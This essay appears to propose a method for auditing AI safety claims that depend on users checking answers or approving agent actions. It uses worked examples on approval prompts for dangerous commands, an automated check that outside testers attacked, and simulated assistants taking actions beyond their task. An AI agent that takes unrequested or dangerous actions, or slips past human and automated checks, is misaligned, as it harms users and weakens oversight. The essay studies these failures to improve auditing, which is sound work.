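| Incident reports | How a condition fails in practice | How often people meet it |

Planted tests are the most direct way to check whether users catch errors, but the result depends heavily on what the auditor plants. In Yan's experiment, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action of a simulated assistant. They blocked 79% of its attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of its attempts to phone the airport. A developer who chose the planted actions could therefore strongly influence the result. The auditor should choose them before seeing any results, and take them from real incidents where possible.

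The auditor also has to define what counts as a failure. Yan distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the user wanted the assistant to take it. If the safety claim is about preventing harm, the auditor should plant actions that are harmful and not just unrequested.

Small tests give imprecise answers. If people catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 71% to 87%. Field experiments have a similar problem with rare harms. A harm that follows 1 answer in 10,000 would occur about twice in a trial with 20,000 answers, which is too few to compare two designs. The trial could still measure how often people check answers, and the auditor could estimate the harm separately.

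Chemical plants provide the precedent for measuring human reliability directly. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) builds on earlier work on collecting data about how often people fail to respond properly when a response is needed. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* says that human error is troublesome to measure at a site, which is one reason some companies give no credit for human responses. An AI developer that can't measure users' compliance could likewise give it no credit in its safety claim.

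### How much compliance does the claim need?

Step 4 uses the formula for typical-use risk, R = p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0. For step 5, the auditor also needs R*, the highest risk that would be acceptable. Rewriting the formula gives

R = r0 − p(r0 − r1)

The claim holds if R is no higher than R*. As long as meeting the condition reduces the risk, so that r0 is greater than r1, this means that p must be at least

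p* = (r0 − R*) / (r0 − r1)

In the earlier chatbot example, an unchecked answer caused harm 100 times in 10,000 and a checked one 5 times. If the acceptable limit is 20 harms in 10,000 answers, p*, the share of answers users would have to check, is (100 − 20)/(100 − 5), or 84%. Users who check 30% fall far short of that. They would have to check 95% at a limit of 10 harms, and about 53% at a limit of 50.

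The threshold p* can also fall outside 0 to 100%. If R* is below r1, p* is above 100%, so the product is too dangerous even when everybody complies. If R* is at or above r0, p* is zero or less, and the claim doesn't need the condition. The developer could then drop the instruction and make a stronger claim.

The risk limit R* is a value judgement, so measurement can't determine it. A developer that calls its product safe has presumably accepted some level of risk, and the auditor can ask what that level is. If the developer won't say, the auditor can publish p* for several values of R* and let readers choose.

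The threshold also assumes that r0 and r1 stay the same when more people comply, which may be optimistic. People who check only because a product pushes them to may check less carefully than those who already did, so r1 could rise with p.

### Why averages mislead

The people who don't meet a condition may also be the ones in most danger. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about medicines. Most go to people who take one medicine and have a doctor, and the rest go to people who take several and have no doctor.

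| | One medicine, has a doctor | Several medicines, no doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Compliance rate | 90% | 20% |
| Harms per 10,000 unchecked answers | 20 | 500 |
| Harms per 10,000 checked answers | 1 | 25 |
| Expected harms | 2.6 | 40.5 |

The chatbot causes about 43 harms, but an auditor who put only the averages into the formula would predict about 14. Across all 10,000 answers, the compliance rate is 83%, r0 is 68 in 10,000 and r1 is 3.4 in 10,000. With a limit of 20 harms, p* would be 74%, so the chatbot would pass comfortably despite causing more than twice the acceptable harm.

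Raising average compliance might barely reduce harm. If a campaign persuaded everyone in the first group to check every answer, overall compliance would rise from 83% to 92%, but harms would fall only from 43 to 41. To bring the total down to 20, the second group would have to check about 69% of the time. If the limit of 20 in 10,000 applied to each group separately, the second group could not meet it at any compliance rate, because 25 in 10,000 of its members would be harmed even if they checked every answer. Whether the limit should apply to each group is another judgement about values, so the auditor should report results for both the overall limit and the per-group limit.

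In general, averages understate the risk when the people who would gain most from complying are the least likely to comply. (The understatement is the negative of the covariance between p and r0 − r1.) Averages can also overstate the risk, for instance if programmers switch off approval prompts mainly where little can go wrong.

An auditor could avoid the error in R by directly measuring the rate of harm separately for checked and unchecked answers. In the example, the rates are about 1.6 in 10,000 for checked answers and 246 in 10,000 for unchecked ones, and with these the formula gives the correct total of 43. But using 246 in the formula for p* would be wrong, because much of that rate is due to which people leave answers unchecked, and that part would remain even if the careful group checked more.

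To decide which groups to separate, the auditor needs some idea of who is vulnerable. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm to a particular user on a seven-point scale, and rates the severity separately. Advice to take on a large debt, for example, gets the top score for likelihood if the user has no income. The same advice might be fine for someone with a good salary, but a test that ignores who is asking would rate it the same for both users.

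### Deciding, and deciding again

In step 6, the auditor can accept a condition if the compliance rate is above p*, with a margin for measurement error, in every group the claim covers. Otherwise, the auditor can go through the remedies in roughly the order that safety engineers use.

Designing the condition out means lowering r0 until the claim holds with little or no compliance from users. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example made a quarter as many harmful errors and users still caught 19 in 20 of them when they checked. With a limit of 20 in 10,000, p* would fall from 84% to 21%, so checking 30% of answers would be enough. Enforcing a condition works best when the product can detect a breach, as when an agent tries to delete a file permanently. If neither remedy is practical, the developer has to either restate the claim to describe the risk in typical use or limit it to people who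 comply.

The auditor should test a remedy before accepting it, because requiring users to review an action doesn't ensure that they judge it well. In one group in Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer handled routine actions and referred the others to the participant. It correctly referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and participants blocked 53.9% of them. That was slightly less than the 59.6% in the group that had to review every action, although the first group saw far fewer prompts.

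Step 7 comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They list shifts in user behaviour among the changes that can make a finding outdated, sometimes within days. They recommend reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, with automated monitoring in between. For a condition of use, a company could monitor its logs for a fall in the compliance rate towards p* and repeat the planted tests when it changes the model.

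The date of an audit matters because the conditions can change, as they did in Claude Code. Anthropic made the automated check the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283. A July audit of approval prompts would therefore describe a default that many users no longer have. The check itself has also changed. After outside testers attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Although the update was clearly an improvement, an auditor couldn't assume that the check would still catch every attack it had caught before.

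### Worked example: 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic's study of approval prompts provides enough data for most of the audit steps. Each paid tester saw one clearly dangerous command. The claim is that prompts keep users safe, and the observable condition is that a person refuses a dangerous command. Anthropic published the totals for the testers and the automated check, along with the 800 and the 6 below. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

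| | Check blocked it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With human review alone, 910 of the 1,053 commands, or 86.4%, would have gone ahead. If reviewers had caught 90% of dangerous commands, a rate a developer might assume in a safety case, only about 105 would have gone ahead. The true miss rate was 8.6 times the assumed one. Chemical companies often assume the same 90% rate for their operators, and *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether that is realistic for a particular alarm.

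A dangerous command runs unless somebody refuses it, so r0 is 100% and r1 is zero. If the developer can accept that 10% of such commands run, the threshold p* is 90%. The measured rate was 13.6%.

The automated check alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. Adding human review would have cut this to 110, or 10.4%, which is only about 5% fewer misses. To bring the miss rate down to 1%, people would have to catch 91% of the commands that the check misses.

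A safety case that treated the person and the check as independent would have been even less accurate. If a person misses 10% of dangerous commands and the check misses 11%, independence predicts that both will miss 1.1%, or about 12 commands, but the real number was 110. Using the testers' true refusal rate raises the prediction to 100, which is still too low. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5.2% of those that it missed, probably because some dangerous commands are harder for both people and software to recognise. HSE (2016) would also give no credit in a chemical plant's risk analysis to an operator with other demands on their time, which a programmer in the middle of a project always has.

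Chance explains little of this result. Allowing for sampling error, the testers' refusal rate was between about 12% and 16%, so the true miss rate was between 8.4 and 8.8 times the assumed one. The 5.2% is less certain, with a range of about 2% to 11%, because it is based on six commands. Both ranges assume the 1,053 trials were independent. If many testers saw the same few commands, the ranges should be wider, especially for the check, which might have repeatedly missed one type of command.

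These ranges cover only the uncertainty within the test. They leave out several differences between the test and real work, including that the test's setting was artificial and the testers had nothing to lose. The study can't show how often dangerous commands occur, so the 86.4% miss rate is not the chance that a session ends in disaster. If 1 command in 10,000 were dangerous, human review alone would let through one dangerous command in about every 11,600 commands. The ratio of 8.6 would stay the same because it compares two miss rates.

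The study may also underrate what people add in real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its early test on real cases, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they have agreed to, but a command planted in a test project gives them no chance to use that knowledge, so the study's six catches out of 116 could be too low a rate for real work. However, those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had already noticed these particular problems.

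Nobody in the study reviewed commands with the check switched on, either, so the figure of 110 assumes that people would have given the same answers. They might pay more attention if they saw five prompts a day instead of a hundred, or less if they trusted the check to catch everything. An auditor would need to run a new test, with people reviewing commands while the check is on, to find out.

The data on false alarms is also incomplete. In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Anthropic didn't publish a comparable figure for the testers, so we can't tell from the study how often human review stops harmless work.

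The decision in step 6 is still fairly easy. The condition can't support a claim that needs people to catch 90% of dangerous commands, since the true rate would be far below p* even if the 13.6% had a large error. Anthropic's choice to rely on the automated check by default fits this result. A restated claim might be that, in a test with clearly dangerous commands, the check blocked 89% and testers who reviewed them by hand refused 14%. This sounds much less reassuring than "keeps users safe", but it could help a company decide whether to give an agent access to its database.

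### Worked example: checking medical answers

"Verify medical answers before acting on them" is harder to audit because nobody knows most of the numbers.

The stated condition depends on several others. The user must have described all the relevant symptoms, be able to reach a pharmacist, a doctor or a reliable website, and have time to ask. The check must also catch the error. In the Oxford trial, people chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than at random, so users who just reread the answer and think about it may catch very few errors.

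An observable version might be: before starting, stopping or changing a medicine because of an answer, the user puts the same question to a pharmacist, a doctor or an official health website. Product logs would miss most of this, so it would be better to ask a random sample of users a day or two later what they did, and to compare their replies with a planted test in which volunteers act on simulated answers that contain known errors. (Planting errors in answers to real patients would obviously be unethical.)

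For steps 4 and 5, the auditor can calculate p* for a range of guesses. Suppose the limit is 10 harms in 10,000 answers. The table shows how often people would have to check, depending on how dangerous the unchecked answers are and how many of the harmful errors a check catches.

| Harms per 10,000 if nobody checks | Checks catch 90% | Checks catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 56% | 100% |
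| 50 | 89% | Impossible |
| 200 | Impossible | Impossible |

The decision depends on measuring the compliance rate in only two of the eight cells, those with 56% and 89%. In the others, the claim holds without any checking, fails unless everyone checks every time, or fails even then. The auditor should therefore first estimate r0, for example by having doctors grade a sample of real answers for the harm they could do to the person who asked, and then estimate the share of errors that a check catches. Until both are roughly known, a large survey of how often people check could waste money.

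Each group needs its own row in the table. People with several prescriptions probably belong further down than people with a cold, and people without a doctor may be unable to comply at all. An average over all medical questions would consist mostly of minor ones and could hide both the people with several prescriptions and those without a doctor.

The auditor doesn't know enough to conclude that the condition holds. She also can't conclude that the chatbot is dangerous, because r0 might be low enough for the claim to hold even if nobody checks. If Green's rule for government agencies applied here, the uncertainty would count against the developer, which chose to rely on the condition and has the best access to the data. Until it produces evidence, the developer could fairly claim that its chatbot gave good answers in a particular test, but not that the chatbot is safe because people check.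 Meanwhile, it could reduce the risk by preventing the worst cases, for instance by having the chatbot decline to plan withdrawal from a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly.

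## Who could carry out the audit, and what are the objections?

No potential auditor has all the evidence. An auditor can run planted tests without a developer's help, but usually needs the developer's records to see what people do in ordinary use.

| Candidate | Data it can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every click and setting in its own products | Has a stake in the result |
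| Hired evaluator | Whatever its contract allows | The developer pays and sets the scope |
| Government body | Whatever the law lets it demand | May keep what it learns confidential |
| Academic researchers | Their own trials and surveys, and chats that volunteers hand over | Rarely see the logs |
| Court | Detailed records about the people in the case | Acts after an injury, on very few users |

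The developer knows the most but can choose not to look. AI Snake Oil argues that companies have an incentive not to look when testing for misuse, because a company that finds it can't prevent a dangerous use has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model attackers can exploit. The essay proposes that outsiders lead such tests, but adds that their funding also needs scrutiny.

Government bodies can sometimes force a company to answer questions. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded details of testing, monitoring and safeguards from seven chatbot developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*. But answers the regulator doesn't publish can't help a parent or a hospital decide whether to believe a safety claim.

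Courts get the most detailed records. Tesla's records showed one driver's 23 "strike outs", and OpenAI gave the court in *Raine* full transcripts under seal. Neither set of records shows how often other people met the same condition.

It would probably be most workable to split the audit between an outside auditor and the developer. The auditor would define the condition and choose the planted errors, the developer would count compliance in its logs, and the auditor would check a sample of the counts. Academics could repeat the planted tests independently, as long as the developer didn't treat them as a breach of its terms, since a researcher who enters a false birthdate to test an age limit is breaking a rule.

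### What developers publish about use

Developers publish more about what people use AI for than about how carefully they use it. In Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations with Claude, a language model summarised each one, leaving out private details. Software grouped similar summaries, the model named the groups, and analysts saw only groups above a minimum size. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, models sorted a sample of messages by topic and purpose so researchers didn't have to read them.

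Topic counts like these give the denominator of a compliance rate. If 5% of 200 million weekly conversations were about health (both numbers are invented), users would have 10 million conversations a week in which they might need to check an answer. The numerator is the number of those conversations in which they do check, and most checking happens outside the chatbot.

When a use is forbidden, counting conversations by topic comes closer to measuring compliance, since every conversation on that topic may be a breach. The count is still rough, because a novelist may ask the same question about poison as someone who plans to use it. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closer still because it counted how often users interrupted the agent, but it didn't count the harmful actions they failed to stop.

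Many developers don't even publish the topics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items they might disclose. The companies averaged 25% on the five items about usage data, such as the amount of use and the countries it comes from. Writer scored 100%, IBM 80%, Anthropic 60% and OpenAI 20%, while Google, Meta and xAI scored 0%. None of the five items is a compliance rate, so an auditor couldn't tell from even a perfect score whether people meet a company's conditions.

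By contrast, all 13 companies published their terms of use and lists of forbidden uses. Wan and colleagues point out that published terms help a company defend itself in court. Voluntary cooperation also seems to be weakening. Only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 14 of 19 the year before.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a later review of 13 developers, found that the public has more information about AI use than ever but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

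### What companies tell their investors

Companies have a stronger reason to be candid in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because they can be liable for misleading investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to test whether companies disclose the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples.

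For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. In half of these (950), no company involved disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

Counting half of the incidents as disclosed is generous. The sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" in a Microsoft filing was enough to match an incident in which the company's chatbot made things up. But disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

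Filings can also show which risks a company foresaw. Tesla listed overreliance and unsafe use as a risk in its filings from February 2016, three years before George McGee crashed while reaching for his phone. Alphabet, Meta and Snap have largely not disclosed the same risk for their chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies tend to disclose harms when somebody can make them pay for the damage. A user who trusts a wrong answer and never learns it was wrong can't make the company pay.

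The study provides less information about deliberate misuse. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because the records often don't include a company's name. OpenAI and Anthropic are also missing because they were private companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes adding an item on AI incidents to Form 8-K, a form that companies already file with the SEC, and requiring large private firms to report publicly as well. That would fill some of the gaps, but a harm that costs investors nothing could still go unreported.

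Under the study's coding rules, coders also separate harm within a system's intended purpose from harm through misuse, and record whether the misuser was the organisation running the system, a user or an outsider. The paper gives no totals for this split. Totals wouldn't measure compliance with most conditions of use, because harm from a system's errors counts as within its purpose. For example, a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented case would probably not count as misusing it. The coders didn't judge whether misuse was foreseeable, which the rules treat as a legal question.

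### Adults who choose the risk

Better data wouldn't settle who should be responsible. Adults ride motorcycles and make bad investments, and most people think that is their own business. A programmer who runs an agent without permission prompts on her own laptop may know better than Anthropic what she stands to lose. If the developer redesigns the product around careless users, she loses time because of them.

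When the person who takes the risk would also suffer the harm, this is a good defence of asking users to check answers and supervise agents. It doesn't work for age limits, which exist because children are less able to make such choices. It also doesn't cover the women whose photographs Grok edited, or an employer whose database an agent deletes. The choice also has to be informed. A user who has heard only that approval prompts keep her safe doesn't know how likely she is to approve a dangerous command. Respecting her choice is therefore a reason to publish the typical-use risk.

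A related objection is that people take less care once somebody else is responsible. If a developer had to pay for every unchecked answer, users would have less reason to check, and the drop in checking could cancel out a modest improvement in the product. In the earlier chatbot example, people check 30% of answers, and about 72 in 10,000 answers lead to harm. If the developer cut harmful errors by a fifth but checking fell to 11%, the risk would be the same as before.

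The objection is most convincing for businesses. A hospital or a software company reads its contracts, buys insurance and can decide how much to spend on checking, so there is a good case for holding it to the safeguards it agreed to add. Consumers rarely read the terms, so a change in legal responsibility that they never hear about is unlikely to affect how carefully they check. They also have other reasons to be careful, since compensation doesn't undo an injury and comparative fault can leave them with part of the loss. Teenagers in crisis are even less likely to consider who would be liable.

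### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers often argue that responsibility should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. That party often seems to be the user. She can refuse a command with one click, and she knows which files matter to her and what other medicines she takes. A developer could spend millions trying to infer those facts.

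The argument justifies asking users for information that only they have, and asking a hospital to choose filters that suit its patients. It is weaker for routine checking, because the time adds up. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and each takes a minute to check, users would spend about 1.7 million hours a day checking them. Software that checked the riskiest answers might be much cheaper.

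A precaution has to be effective as well as easy. Refusing a command takes almost no effort, yet Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones. If effort is the only criterion, the argument gives an absurd result for deliberate abuse, since a fraudster could effortlessly prevent the fraud by not committing it. AI Snake Oil mentions the principle when it proposes that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. Reviewing an account's hundreds of past requests is easier than judging each one as it arrives.

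### If safety depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also contains the more fundamental objection that harm depends on facts unavailable to the model, such as whether the text it writes is a student's homework, or whether someone will add misleading commentary to its accurate news summary. No developer can therefore guarantee that its model is safe, and it seems unfair to blame one for failing to.

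This is a strong defence of leaving some prohibited uses to rules and outside safeguards. The argument also helps developers of open-weight models, who cannot control where other people run them. But the essay sets aside overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and says that studying models does make sense there. It therefore offers little support for relying on users to check answers, which is the most common condition.

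The objection is also weaker when the developer controls much of the context. Anthropic designs the approval prompt and decides when it appears, and OpenAI decides what happens when someone says they are 13. An audit requires only evidence, not a guarantee. It is fair to ask for that evidence, because a developer that calls its product safe if people behave in a certain way has already made a claim about context.

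### Tools that people would lose

Stricter duties could push developers to withhold useful products. AI Snake Oil argues that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. A developer held responsible for every unchecked medical reply might block all medical questions, which would most hurt people without a doctor.

An auditor should therefore compare a product with what people would otherwise do. Suppose 72 of every 10,000 people without a doctor come to harm after using a chatbot, but 120 would have come to harm with nobody to ask. Withdrawing the chatbot would harm another 48 people per 10,000. The essay recommends measuring risk this way, as the extra risk compared with existing tools.

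That is a good reason to keep offering answers that people often fail to check, but it doesn't justify calling the answers safe because people check them. The developer can keep the product and correct the claim. Some restrictions also take very little away from users. The essay accepts refusing to generate any nude images as a worthwhile trade-off, even though a few requests would be harmless. Blocking sexualised edits of strangers' photographs is even easier to justify.

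### The cost to privacy

Measuring compliance can be intrusive. A developer would have to track users outside the product to learn whether they called a pharmacist, and might have to ask everyone for an identity document to learn how many users are under 13. Conversations about illness or suicide are among the most private records a company can hold, and hackers or hostile lawyers may also want them.

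But an auditor needs a compliance rate, which doesn't require a file on every user. About 1,000 randomly chosen users are enough to estimate it to within roughly three percentage points, if they agree to take part and answer accurately. Volunteers may be more careful than other users, so planted tests would still be useful. Partnership on AI also concludes that companies hosting their own services can study how and why people use them without compromising privacy. One way is to group conversations, as Anthropic does, though someone could still be identifiable in a small or unusual group.

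The privacy objection is strongest against universal age checks and tracking open-weight models on other people's computers. It hardly applies to approval prompts, because the product already records the clicks and the auditor needs only the totals.

### A company's own evidence

A company that measures how its safeguards fail creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Anthropic's study of approval prompts, for example, would be obvious evidence in a lawsuit over a deleted database. Wan and colleagues accept that reporting risks could bring more lawsuits. Bernard and Hendrix describe how the states suing OpenAI cite the company's own admissions about an incident involving its agents.

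Securities law can also give companies a reason to stay silent. As Allmendinger and colleagues explain, private investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission. But a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the harm has happened. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle such a charge over the misuse of user data. So a cautious lawyer might well advise a company not to measure compliance at all.

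This objection applies to every condition of use, and it doesn't show that any of them works. It explains why companies stay ignorant, which is a reason to change their incentives. Ignorance also protects companies less than it seems to, because a court can find that misuse was foreseeable even if the company never counted it.

One remedy is to require every large developer to publish the same measurements, so that no company is singled out for reporting honestly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

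Legislators could also give companies limited legal protection by making compliance rates inadmissible as evidence if a company measures them and publishes them promptly. Negligence law already tends to treat repairs made after an accident this way. Injured people would lose some useful evidence, so the protection should end if the company sees a poor result and keeps making the same safety claim.
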